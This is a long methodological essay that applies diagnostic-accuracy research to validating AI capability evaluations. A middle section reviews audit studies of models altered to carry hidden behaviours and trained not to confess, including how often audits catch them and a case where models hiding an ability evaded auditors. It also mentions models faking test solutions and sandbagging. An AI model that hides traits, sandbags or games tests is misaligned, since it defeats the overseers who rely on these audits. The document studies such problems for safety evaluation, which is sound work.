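A study can lose its borderline cases even if it recruits no healthy controls. Researchers who don't take every eligible patient in turn can skip the difficult ones, which may be why such studies had odds ratios 1.5 times as high. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives an example from ultrasound scans for blood clots in the leg. When Kline and colleagues recruited patients consecutively and had emergency doctors do the scans, sensitivity was 70% and specificity 89%. Other studies of the same question, which had not recruited consecutively, reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 92% or more. They may have left out complicated cases, patients who were hard to scan, or unclear results. Because these are separate studies, some of the gap could also come from differences in who did the scans.

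Leaving patients out of a study can also make a test look worse. Rutjes and colleagues point out that if the reference standard is expensive or invasive, doctors may not use it on patients whose diagnosis seems obvious, so the study loses its easy cases. They think these opposite effects may explain why Lijmer's group found no average effect of non-consecutive recruitment, while another review found lower accuracy.

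Rutjes and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the 0.5 in the table. Doctors refer patients for a test when they are unsure of the diagnosis. Patients who almost certainly have the disease may go straight to treatment, and those who almost certainly don't may never be tested. If that is right, removing the clear-cut cases from both ends halves the odds ratio. They call this explanation speculation, but the interval of 0.3 to 0.9 makes a real fall likely.

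Researchers can also lose borderline cases after the test, by discarding results they can't interpret. In scans of the coronary arteries, calcium deposits can make a segment unreadable. Schuetz and colleagues pooled studies of these scans and compared ways of handling such segments. When they counted every unreadable result as an error, the area under the curve was 0.93. With the other approaches, such as leaving out the unreadable segments or the patients who had them, it was between 0.96 and 0.99. Rutjes and colleagues couldn't estimate this effect across their 487 studies, because fewer than half the papers reported what happened to uninterpretable results.

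The largest difference in accuracy reported in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* comes from a meta-analysis of magnetic resonance imaging for ruptured silicone breast implants. Accuracy was 14 times as high in studies of women with symptoms as in studies of women without them, but only twice as high as in studies that mixed the two groups. The fourteenfold difference is presumably a ratio of odds ratios, since any sensitivity above about 7% would exceed 100% if multiplied by 14.

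### Prevalence as a stand-in for case mix

Few studies report how severe their patients' disease was, but nearly all report how many patients had it, so researchers have used prevalence as a rough substitute for case mix. Where a disease is common, as in a specialist clinic, the patients who have it tend to be sicker, and the others tend to have a condition that resembles it.

*The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analysed 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. It excluded two-gate studies, in which the researchers set the prevalence themselves. It sorted the studies within each meta-analysis into four groups, from lowest to highest prevalence. The odds that the test caught a true case were 1.17, 1.32 and 1.47 times as high in the second, third and fourth groups as in the first. The odds that it correctly cleared a person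 without the disease were 0.74, 0.65 and 0.47 times as high.

If a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in the lowest group, these ratios give 85% and 81% in the highest. Murad and colleagues found larger differences when they compared studies with a prevalence above 75% to those with 25% or less. By their figures, the same test's sensitivity would rise from 80% to 89% and its specificity would fall from 90% to 72%. Sensitivity and specificity also move in opposite directions in the noise model when the whole group shifts past the line.

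Murad and colleagues report that an earlier analysis of 23 meta-analyses, by Leeflang's group in 2013, found lower specificity at higher prevalence but no consistent change in sensitivity. Some changes reached 40 percentage points. Murad and colleagues suggest that the earlier analysis was too small to detect an effect on sensitivity.

Prevalence can also change measured accuracy when the severity of patients' illness stays the same. Murad and colleagues mention an imperfect reference standard as one possible cause. Suppose that a test's true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and that the reference standard mislabels 2% of people with the disease and 2% of people without it, independently of the test's own errors. At a prevalence of 10%, the reference standard labels 116 of every 1,000 people as diseased, but 18 of them are healthy, and most of those 18 will correctly test negative.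 Measured sensitivity is therefore only 78%, compared with 88% at a prevalence of 50%. Measured specificity falls slightly between the same two prevalences, from 90% to 88%. Murad and colleagues found changes in the same directions, so labelling errors may explain some of their pattern.

### Before and after referral

A more direct way to study case mix is to compare the same test on patients who see a family doctor with a complaint and on patients already referred to a specialist. Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025) did this for 13 tests in *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, using 156 studies from nine systematic reviews. They left out most two-gate studies. From Usher-Smith and colleagues' warning about moving a test from hospital to primary care, we would expect lower sensitivity and higher specificity before referral.

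None of the 13 tests followed that pattern. Seven showed the opposite, with higher sensitivity and lower specificity before referral. Both measures were higher before referral for two tests and lower for four.

| Type of test | Number of tests | Change in sensitivity before referral | Change in specificity before referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs and symptoms | 7 | +3 to +30 points | −12 to +3 points |
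| Biomarkers | 4 | −11 to +21 points | −19 to −1 points |
| Questionnaire | 1 | +10 points | −7 points |
| Ultrasound | 1 | −22 points | −7 points |

Some tests had only three or four studies in one of the settings, and the confidence intervals overlapped for six of the seven signs and symptoms, so the results are weak evidence about any single test. But if the expected pattern were strong and general, at least a few of the 13 tests should have shown it.

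Vijfschagt and colleagues suggest several reasons. A family doctor who misses a melanoma or a bowel cancer does serious harm, so family doctors may call a sign positive on weaker evidence than specialists do. This raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, and it could outweigh the effect of milder disease. In the noise model, this is a change in the cutoff as well as in the cases. The ultrasound test for inflamed sinuses had lower sensitivity and specificity before referral, which might reflect milder disease and less experienced examiners. Prevalence was generally higher after referral, with a median of 32% against 19%, but influenza and streptococcal throat infections were more common among family doctors' patients, since few people with them need a specialist.

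These results don't contradict Murad and colleagues, who asked about prevalence and averaged over thousands of studies. Vijfschagt and colleagues compared settings, which differ in who does the test and how, without averaging across tests. A pattern that holds on average may not hold for the next test. We can therefore rely on the earlier prediction, that sensitivity falls and specificity rises when a developer moves from large AI models to small ones, only if the evaluation, its cutoff and the way people run it stay the same.

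### Reviews in which control groups made little difference

Two recent reviews tested for inflation by removing the studies with control groups and pooling the rest. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, reviewed an automated test that detects the DNA of tuberculosis bacteria in samples from the spine. Nine studies gave a pooled sensitivity of 77% and specificity of 100%. Without the four that had control groups, the figures were 80% and 99%. Sensitivity rose slightly, whereas it would have fallen if the control groups had inflated it.

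There may have been little room for clear-cut controls to inflate specificity. The test looks for the DNA of one organism, which a patient with a different spinal disease doesn't carry, so specificity was already almost perfect in every study. The controls probably had some other spinal disease, because they gave samples from the spine, which surgeons don't take from healthy volunteers. With five studies left, the interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so the review could have missed a substantial change. The choice of reference standard mattered much more. When Ye and colleagues counted only patients with a positive bacterial culture as infected, specificity fell to 62%. They attribute this mainly to the culture, which misses many true cases because spinal samples contain few bacteria.

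*Clinical accuracy of instrument-based SARS-CoV-2 antigen diagnostic tests* (Manten, Katzenschlager and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger review, covering 117 studies of machine-read COVID-19 antigen tests, 32 of which had a case-control design. Pooled sensitivity was 76.0% with the case-control studies and 76.6% without them, and specificity was 98.5% either way.

Yet the antigen tests' sensitivity varied widely with who was tested. Laboratories measure the amount of virus in a sample by counting how many rounds of copying its genetic material needs before it becomes detectable, so a low count means a lot of virus. The tests had a sensitivity of 99.6% among people with a count below 20 and 26.4% among those with a count of 30 or more. Sensitivity was 79.9% in people with symptoms and 50.3% in people without.

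A researcher could have reported almost any sensitivity between 26% and 99% by choosing which infected people to include. If 90% of them had a very low count and the rest had a count of 30 or more, sensitivity would be 92%. With equal numbers of each, it would be 63%. Removing the case-control studies changed nothing, apparently because as a group they had about the same mixture of infected people as the others. The label "case-control" doesn't indicate how much virus the participants carried, which Manten and colleagues consider the main influence on sensitivity.

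### What to expect from an extreme-group result

Extreme groups usually make a test look better than it is. Lijmer's interval lies entirely above 1. The best estimate from Rutjes and colleagues is also above 1, but their interval includes values below 1. The two reviews that found no change are only weak evidence against this, because they removed every study with a control group, whether or not its cases were extreme, and in one of them the controls were probably not healthy people.

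The evidence doesn't provide a correction factor. Suppose a report gives a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, measured on severe cases and healthy controls. Dividing the odds ratio by Lijmer's 3.0 lowers both to about 92%, and dividing it by 4.9 lowers them to about 90%. Using the ends of the confidence interval around 4.9 instead gives 76% and 96%. These figures are for the average test, and the Limulus assay and the CAGE questionnaire show that two tests evaluated with the same design can differ widely.

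Readers learn more from results broken down by severity, such as the sensitivity of the antigen tests at each level of virus. A doctor who knows roughly how much virus her patients carry can use the figure that applies to them, whatever the study's design. The equivalent for an AI evaluation would be accuracy at each distance from the capability threshold. Such breakdowns are uncommon in medicine. Of the 92 systematic reviews that Murad and colleagues drew on, only 14 discussed the spectrum effect as a possible influence on accuracy, and only 7 gave separate results by prevalence.

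## Choosing the models on which to validate a capability evaluation

The medical evidence suggests that the choice of cases for validating a capability evaluation can matter as much as the size of the study. A sensible order is to name the decision the evaluation will inform, list the models the developer will apply it to, and then look for validation cases that resemble them.

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can substantially help a novice do laboratory work with viruses, and must decide whether its next release needs them. The list of models to decide about might include the finished model, a copy with web search, a smaller and cheaper version, and an update planned for three months later. These models have similar general skill, and the developer is unsure about most of them. A small model from 2023 isn't on the list, so if an evaluation correctly rates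 it as harmless, that is little evidence that the evaluation can inform the decision. Similarly, Dr B's list would have consisted of people with sore throats, and few of the patients at an orthopaedic clinic have one.

The validation cases should lie about as far from the threshold as the models on the list. They should also be alike in general skill, so that the evaluation can't succeed by measuring general skill instead, and they should run under the conditions in which the developer will use the evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers keep copies of their models with reduced safety restrictions for testing, because people with few resources can often get around those restrictions. A developer that will evaluate such a copy should also validate the evaluation on such copies.

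### Where borderline models come from

An old small model and a new large one are the easiest cases to find, and their labels are almost certainly right. Other sources provide more borderline cases, but their labels are usually less certain.

| Source of cases | What it offers | What it confounds with the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Old small models and new large ones | Labels that are almost certainly right | Nearly everything, including fluency and general knowledge |
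| Successive releases from one developer | Smaller gaps, and models like those on the list | Release date, general skill and changes in safety training |
| Checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Gaps as small as the developer likes | General skill, and the poor instruction-following of unfinished models |
| One model with and without tools or specialist training | Nearly constant general skill | Familiarity with the test's format or questions |
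| Deliberately altered models | A trait that researchers know is there, because they put it there | Traces of the alteration itself |
| People of graded skill | Evidence of skill from outside the test | Everything that differs between people and models |

Checkpoints are attractive because a model passes through every lower level of ability during training. If the finished model is past the threshold, some checkpoint was probably close to the threshold, although nobody knows which. But an early checkpoint may fail a test merely because it can't yet follow instructions. The Forum notes that benchmark results may not be informative before fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. Some developers are trying to evaluate a late checkpoint and then use automated measures to confirm that the finished model hasn't changed much, but the Forum says these techniques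 aren't yet reliable.

The best way to check whether a score merely follows general skill is to compare two models that differ in the relevant skill and little else, like models A and B in the earlier example. A developer can make such a pair by training one of two copies of a model on laboratory protocols. If both copies get the same score, but specialists agree that the trained copy gives better help, the evaluation isn't measuring the relevant skill. The developer must keep the test questions out of the training material, or the trained copy's score will rise because it has seen the answers.

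To check that an evaluation gives similar scores to models with similar knowledge, a developer can compare a safety-trained model with a copy that has fewer restrictions. The two have nearly the same knowledge, but an evaluation that marks refusals as wrong answers will give them very different scores. A developer that validated the evaluation on successive releases might miss this problem, because a later model that knows more might also refuse more.

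The Forum points out that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools that appear later. It is therefore better to label each combination of model and tools as a separate case. A model that crosses the threshold only with a web browser would then have two labels, one with the browser and one without.

A test is easier to validate on people than on models, because a virologist's training and laboratory record are evidence of skill that doesn't depend on the test. If senior virologists outscore doctoral researchers, who outscore students, the test measures something that virologists learn. But people usually learn the facts and the practical skill together, so a test of facts can rank them correctly by practical skill. A model can learn the facts from text without any laboratory practice, so the same test may not rank models correctly by practical skill. The Forum adds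 that human results depend on how much time people have, what they may look up, how much they already know and whether they have a reason to try hard.

### Audits checked on deliberately altered models

Researchers often use deliberately altered models to check automated audits, in which one AI model questions another to detect unwanted behaviour. These audits look for tendencies rather than dangerous abilities, but the validation problem is the same. A study that compares models given a trait with unaltered models is a two-gate study, and the important question is how much the two groups differ.

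Anthropic's Bloom automatically generates tests of a model's behaviour. Given a description of a behaviour, it invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, plays them through with the model under test, and has an AI judge score each play-through, or "rollout", from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of rollouts that score 7 or more. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) checked the tool on ten quirks, such as flattering users or becoming increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. For each quirk, they compared a Claude model instructed to behave that way with the same model without the instructions, using 50 rollouts per version and repeating the comparison three times. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks.

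Self-promotion was the exception. When Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that the model without instructions promoted itself about as often as the model with them. Bloom had probably measured both correctly, and the label "negative" was wrong.

Several features of the design made the altered models easy to distinguish from the normal ones. The altered models were following explicit instructions, and Bloom built its scenarios from the same text, so the test's definition of the trait matched the instructions exactly. (The judge did not see the instructions, which is the independence that Ransohoff and Feinstein asked for.) Gupta and colleagues normally used Claude Sonnet 4, but switched to Claude Sonnet 3.7 for any quirk they knew Sonnet 4 already showed. In a medical study, this would be like replacing controls who turn out to have mild symptoms with healthier people.

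The groups were not always far apart, though. According to Bloom's summaries, the model without instructions showed worrying emotional bonding in 40% of rollouts, and was highly prone to faking solutions to programming tests in 42%. One altered model, whose quirk should appear only with certain users, scored 1 to 3 in 60% of its rollouts and 7 to 9 in 24%. Bloom separated these pairs too, which is some evidence that it can detect moderate differences. But Gupta and colleagues tested each quirk only with and without instructions. They did not try a model told to flatter users slightly, or only now and then, so we can't tell from these results how weak a quirk Bloom could detect.

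The gap also depends on which AI model conducts the conversations. When Gupta and colleagues reran some of the comparisons with different models in that role, the difference for the growing-enthusiasm quirk was about 1 point with GPT-5 and about 6 with the others. The same altered model can therefore look like a clear-cut case or a borderline one, depending on the version of the test.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used altered models that were harder to catch. They trained copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of 14 behaviours. These range from flattery, which shows up in ordinary conversation, to a subtle preference for Russia's interests, which shows up only in policy discussions. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents that describe the model as behaving that way. They then trained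 the models not to confess, using a milder or a stronger method. This gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in all.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested how strongly each model showed its trait by running it through 50 scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour. Every model showed its behaviour more often than the untrained Llama did. The behaviours were harder to identify in the audits, in which an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits using only ordinary conversation. The researchers also gave it 12 tools, one at a time, and the best raised the success rate to 58.0%.

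Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger training. The best tool had the target model continue raw text from many different openings supplied by a second AI model. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups of models trained on documents. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse. Researchers who tested only on models trained on documents would have recommended a tool that hardly helps on the hardest group. Sheshadri and colleagues had also refined their tools on 12 models that all had the milder training, which may have contributed to the difference.

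AuditBench therefore covers a much wider range of difficulty than Bloom's check, but its models vary in the kind of behaviour and in how well they hide it. Every behaviour received the same amount of training, either 6,000 conversations, half of them demonstrations, or 40,000 documents. A researcher who wanted weaker traits could train copies of a model on 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 demonstrations, much as Bigelow gave his volunteers different doses of the same drug. The success rate of audits at each level would show how marked a trait must be for them to detect it.

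The main results also include no audits of unaltered models, so the success rates are a kind of sensitivity with no specificity to go with it. An investigator that must submit ten guesses will submit ten about an unaltered model too, and the results give no way to tell a well-founded guess from a false alarm. Sheshadri and colleagues mention the related problem that Llama already had quirks before they altered it, so an investigator might report a real quirk that they hadn't implanted.

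An audit could also do well on altered models by detecting the alteration rather than the tendency it is meant to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn, citing Minder and colleagues, that this kind of narrow training changes a small part of the model in ways that researchers can read fairly easily. A tendency that arises gradually during ordinary training may leave no such trace.

For capability evaluations, the most relevant altered model is one trained to hide an ability, since it is a positive that looks like a negative. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors had to find such models. Auditors who could question the models but not examine their internal workings could not identify them.

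### Many models from few families

AuditBench consists of 56 models, each audited 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits. The evidence is still limited, because the models cover only 14 behaviours and the main results come from one base model. Sheshadri and colleagues also made versions from a second, smaller model, Qwen 3 14B. They say that tools may perform differently on other models.

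Models from one family share training data, methods and habits, so a test that misjudges one of them is likely to misjudge the others. Survey statisticians have a formula for this situation. If researchers sample n cases in groups of m, and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. Suppose a developer validates an evaluation on 30 models, ten from each of three families, and the errors within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The 30 models are worth 30 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 5.5. If the correlation were 1, they would be worth 3.

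The number of independent models matters most when the results look perfect. If an evaluation classifies 30 independent models correctly, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate on such models is below about 10%. With the equivalent of 5.5 independent models, that limit rises to about 42%. Rerunning the same 30 models or adding ten more checkpoints from the same families would reduce the random error in each score but barely change the limit.

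Validation is weaker if model families line up with the labels. If every model past the threshold comes from one developer and every model short of it from another, the evaluation might separate them by a habit of phrasing rather than by capability. At a minimum, each family should include models on both sides of the threshold, so that they can be compared within the family. Three families would still provide only three independent comparisons.

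### The missing reference standard

Researchers who alter a model know what they trained it to do, but they don't have a known answer to check against for an ordinary model. The closest thing to a reference standard is a threat simulation, which compares novices who have the model with novices who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory.

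They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. The study ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they made was harmless. The staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group.

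The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

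Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model after the fact that combined all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this sort about 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). There were other signs of modest help. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and people with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

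Suppose a developer had set its threshold at doubling a novice's chance of success. The interval for a typical task includes both 1 and 2, so the models might have given no help or might have been past the threshold. The label is still uncertain after eight weeks and more than 22,000 hours of people's time in the laboratory. The trial also gives only one label for all the models, because participants could switch freely between them. It measured the effect of having all of them and doesn't show which were better. To label ten models separately, a developer would need ten such comparisons.

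Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, and about 1,500 in each to have the same chance of detecting a 1.42-fold rise. A small effect is what makes a model borderline, so labeling borderline models, which are the cases that matter most, requires the largest trials.

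The label also depends on the task that researchers choose as the standard. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a much larger effect on biology tasks done at a computer than Hong and colleagues found in their trial. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, since accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. If the threshold is about help in a laboratory, a developer who took its labels from computer tasks might call a model positive when a trial like Hong and colleagues' would find no clear effect. The two studies' results may also differ because they used different participants and models. Hong and colleagues warn that their result isn't an estimate of the worst case, because models and people's skill at using them keep improving.

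Uncertain labels also make a good evaluation look worse than it is, as an imperfect reference standard does to a diagnostic test in medicine. Researchers can't run a trial for every model, but a panel of specialists is one cheaper option. In some medical studies where no single test can settle the diagnosis, doctors follow the patients for a time, and then a panel reviews all the records and decides who had the disease. A developer could ask specialists to review everything known about a model, including how people used it after release. The specialists would have to do this without seeing the model's score on the evaluation, because otherwise their verdicts would partly repeat that score.

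A direct test of a dangerous-capability evaluation would compare its scores with independent labels on models near the threshold. None of these studies does that. Bloom and AuditBench deal with behavioural traits, and Hong and colleagues measured how much help models gave but did not use the result to check an evaluation's cutoff. The Forum acknowledges in its own report that the validity of benchmarks is "often under-assessed".

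### When positives are rare

When a developer first needs an evaluation, few models are past the threshold, and perhaps none are. Doctors face the same problem with uncommon diseases. Only about 1 in 170 adults who see a family doctor about a persistent cough has lung cancer. Holtman, Berger and colleagues, in *Practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low prevalence situations*, work through the case of inflammatory bowel disease, which affects about 1% of children who see a family doctor with lasting stomach complaints. To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 percentage points, researchers would have to recruit more than 6,000 children in order to find 61 with the disease. The review describes six designs that save on one part of this work or another. Five of them suit a single test and a single condition, or two rival tests:

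| Design | Who takes the test | Who gets the reference standard | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Everyone recruited, with extra people from a high-risk group | Everyone recruited | The test may be more sensitive in the high-risk group |
| Nested | All positives and a random sample of negatives | Everyone | The reference standard may cost too much |
| Two-phase | Everyone | Everyone who tests positive and a random sample of the rest | A few missed positives can change the result greatly |
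| Two tests compared | Everyone takes both | Only people positive on at least one | The study shows only which test is better |
| Two-gate | Known positives and known negatives | Everyone, before the study | The groups may be too clear-cut |

(The sixth, the comprehensive study, examines many tests and many diseases at once, and is where the specialist panel comes from.)

Nested sampling can save researchers effort while keeping the case mix intact. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* (Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2008) used complete data on 1,295 consecutive patients whose family doctors suspected a blood clot in the leg, 289 of whom had one. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller samples that included all 289 and a random selection of the others, and checked whether the accuracy of two tests was the same as in the full group.

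The sample gave the same results as the full group, provided the researchers allowed for the sampling. It had equal numbers of patients with and without a clot, and a blood test called D-dimer was abnormal in 271 of the 289 with a clot and typically in 178 of the 289 without. From these counts alone, a patient with an abnormal result would have a 60% chance of a clot. But the sample included only 289 of the 1,006 patients without a clot, so each represents 3.48 patients. Multiplying 178 by 3.48 gives about 620, which lowers the chance to 30%, the same as in the full group. Sensitivity and specificity don't need this correction, because the patients without a clot were chosen at random and include borderline cases in their usual proportion. In an ordinary two-gate study, the researchers don't know how many people the controls represent, so they can't make the correction.

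Nested sampling runs the test under study on only some subjects but requires the reference standard for all of them. The two-phase design fits capability evaluations better, because a question-and-answer test usually takes far less work than a good label. Suppose a developer has 40 versions of its models, counting checkpoints and copies with different tools, and its evaluation flags 8 of them as past the threshold. An expert panel labels all 8 and a random 8 of the other 32. It finds that 6 of the flagged versions and 1 of the 8 unflagged versions it labelled are truly past the threshold.

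The evaluation caught 6 of the 7 known positives, a sensitivity of 86%. But each unflagged version that the panel examined represents 4 unflagged versions, so the evaluation probably missed about 4 positives, and its sensitivity is 6 out of 10, or 60%. This estimate is very unstable. If the panel had found no positives among the 8 unflagged versions it examined, the estimated sensitivity would be 100%, and if it had found 2, it would be 43%. The developer could make the estimate more stable by having the panel label more of the unflagged versions, especially those that scored just under the cutoff, as long as the developer records what share of versions it chose from each range of scores.

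Holtman and colleagues point out that the stratified design works only if the test is equally accurate in the high-risk and low-risk groups, and that researchers often lack evidence for this. A developer that takes nearly all its positives from its largest models would be making the same assumption about its larger and smaller models.

### Clear-cut cases first, and the trouble with only hard ones

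Extreme groups are still useful early in a test's development, as Rutjes and colleagues argued. Holtman and colleagues explain that if a test performs poorly even on definite cases and healthy controls, researchers can stop there and save the cost of a larger study.

In the noise model, a bad result on easy cases predicts a worse one on hard cases. If an evaluation correctly classifies only 70% of models that are two units from the threshold, its error must have a standard deviation of about 3.8. It will then correctly classify only about 55% of models that are half a unit away, barely better than chance. Before abandoning the evaluation, though, the developer should check whether the strong models refused tasks or deliberately underperformed, which the Forum lists among the reasons a capable model may score low.

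Because easy cases can make a test look better than it is, a developer might use only hard ones. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) did so in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, a benchmark they describe as "deliberately spectrum-biased". They argue that AI models had earned a reputation for expert-level radiology on public collections of scans that contain mostly common diseases with obvious signs. They chose 50 difficult scans and asked for the single most specific diagnosis. Here the AI models are the diagnostic test, and the scans are the cases.

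Four qualified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees 45%. The best AI model, GPT-5 as of August 2025, scored 30%. Datta and colleagues cite another study in which an earlier OpenAI model, o1, scored 59% on a radiology society's daily case questions, about the same as expert radiologists. Part of the gap may come from the exam-style format of the society's questions. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of cases limits how far the results apply to routine practice. A hospital that used the 30% figure to predict errors on everyday scans would make the opposite mistake to Dr B's and expect far too many.

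Hard cases aren't necessarily borderline. Datta and colleagues used difficult scans but accepted only those with one unambiguous diagnosis, leaving out any that had many possible explanations or needed other tests to settle. This makes the marking fair, but it also removes patients whose condition is itself doubtful, so a high score on the remaining scans wouldn't show that a model can handle such patients.

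A set of only hard cases also gives little information about weaker models. Grok-4 scored 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%, and nobody can tell from a score that close to zero whether a model falls slightly or far short of a trainee's standard. If a developer built a virology evaluation entirely from problems that most specialists can't solve, several successive models might score close to zero while their ability rose towards the threshold. To detect that progress, the developer needs to include some questions that models well below the threshold can answer.

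## Checking that scores still rank models of similar ability

Once a developer has labelled models for validation, it can check whether the evaluation ranks them correctly. A high overall correlation may come mostly from pairs of models that are easy to rank. The developer should therefore calculate the agreement between scores and labels for all pairs, for only the pairs close in ability, and for each size of ability gap separately. Researchers in machine translation and text summarisation have done this for programs that grade translations and summaries.

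### Counting pairs

Kendall's tau is a convenient measure of agreement between two rankings. It is the share of pairs that they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 1 means the rankings agree on every pair, 0.5 means they agree on 75% of pairs, and 0 means they agree on half, as they would by chance.

In the noise model, where each score has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of ranking two models correctly depends on the gap between their true abilities. The table also shows the effect of making the test four times as long, which halves random errors but doesn't change errors that come from some other skill.

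| Gap in true ability | Ranked correctly | With four times the questions, if errors are random | With four times the questions, if errors come from another skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 99.8% | 92% |
| 1 | 76% | 92% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 76% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 56% | 53% |

Agreement therefore falls towards 50% among similar models for any imperfect test, and the fall alone doesn't show which kind of error caused it. Lengthening the test helps to distinguish the kinds of error, as does looking at pairs of models that the labels clearly separate but the scores do not, like models A and B in the earlier example.

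The labels have errors too. If the scores and the labels each rank 75% of close pairs correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on only 62.5% of those pairs. A developer can estimate how much of the disagreement comes from the labels by collecting two independent sets of labels and checking how often the two sets agree.

The developer also has to choose whether to sort pairs of models by the difference in their scores or in their labels. Sorting by scores shows how far to trust a small score difference, while sorting by labels shows whether the evaluation can distinguish models that really are similar.

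### Translation systems and their outliers

Translation researchers mostly compare systems using automatic metrics, programs that score translations. The best known, BLEU, measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with one written by a person. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) checks such metrics against human ratings every year. In 2019, the best metrics had correlations as high as 0.9 with human ratings across all the systems. But for 7 of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as the organisers restricted the comparison to the best systems, and it approached zero or turned negative when only four were left.

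Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed the 2019 data to find out why. Annotators had rated translations on a scale from 0 to 100, usually giving 1,500 to 2,500 ratings per system. Mathur and colleagues measured the correlation between metric scores and human ratings within a window of four or eight systems, which they moved along the ranking from worst to best. The correlation rose and fell irregularly, whereas it should have declined steadily if metrics were less accurate for high-quality translations in particular. For translation from German to English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although the two groups have three systems in common.

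Noise alone could produce this instability. If a metric had no relation to human ratings, and both followed normal distributions, the correlation over four systems would be equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. Mathur and colleagues found the same instability in any small set of similar systems, and concluded that they had too little data to say whether metrics are less reliable for good systems.

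They did find a serious problem with outliers, systems much better or much worse than the rest. They identified these from the human ratings alone and recalculated each metric's correlation without them. English to German had 22 systems, two of them outliers. The last column of the table applies the range-restriction formula from earlier, assuming that removing the outliers cut the spread of quality to 35% of its original value. The 35% was chosen to fit the first five metrics and doesn't come from the ratings.

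| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the 2 outliers | Expected from the narrower range |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| TER | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.63 |

The correlations for the first five metrics fell about as much as expected from the narrower range. Two easy cases had been hiding these metrics' imperfections. YiSi-2's correlation should have fallen to about 0.63, but it fell to about zero. YiSi-2 is the only one of the six that compares a translation with the original text instead of a human translation. Almost all of its apparent skill came from correctly giving the worst system a very low score. With 20 systems left, the 95% interval for its correlation runs from about −0.45 to 0.43, so YiSi-2 may have some ability to rank ordinary systems, but probably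 much less than its original correlation of 0.92 suggested.

Other language pairs follow this pattern less closely. For English to Kazakh, removing two outliers lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.85 to 0.58 and TER's from 0.94 to 0.55, but chrF's fell only from 0.97 to 0.90. Outliers can also make a metric look worse than it is. For Gujarati to English, BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 without the outlier, which most metrics had scored too highly. Developers should therefore report the correlation both with and without the extreme models.

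Mathur and colleagues then looked at all 1,362 pairs of systems and compared BLEU's verdict on each with the human one:

| Difference in BLEU | What the human ratings showed |
|---|---|
| Not statistically significant | One system significantly better in about half the pairs |
| Significant, up to 3 points | No significant difference in more than half the pairs |
| Significant, 3 to 5 points | No significant difference in about a quarter of the pairs |

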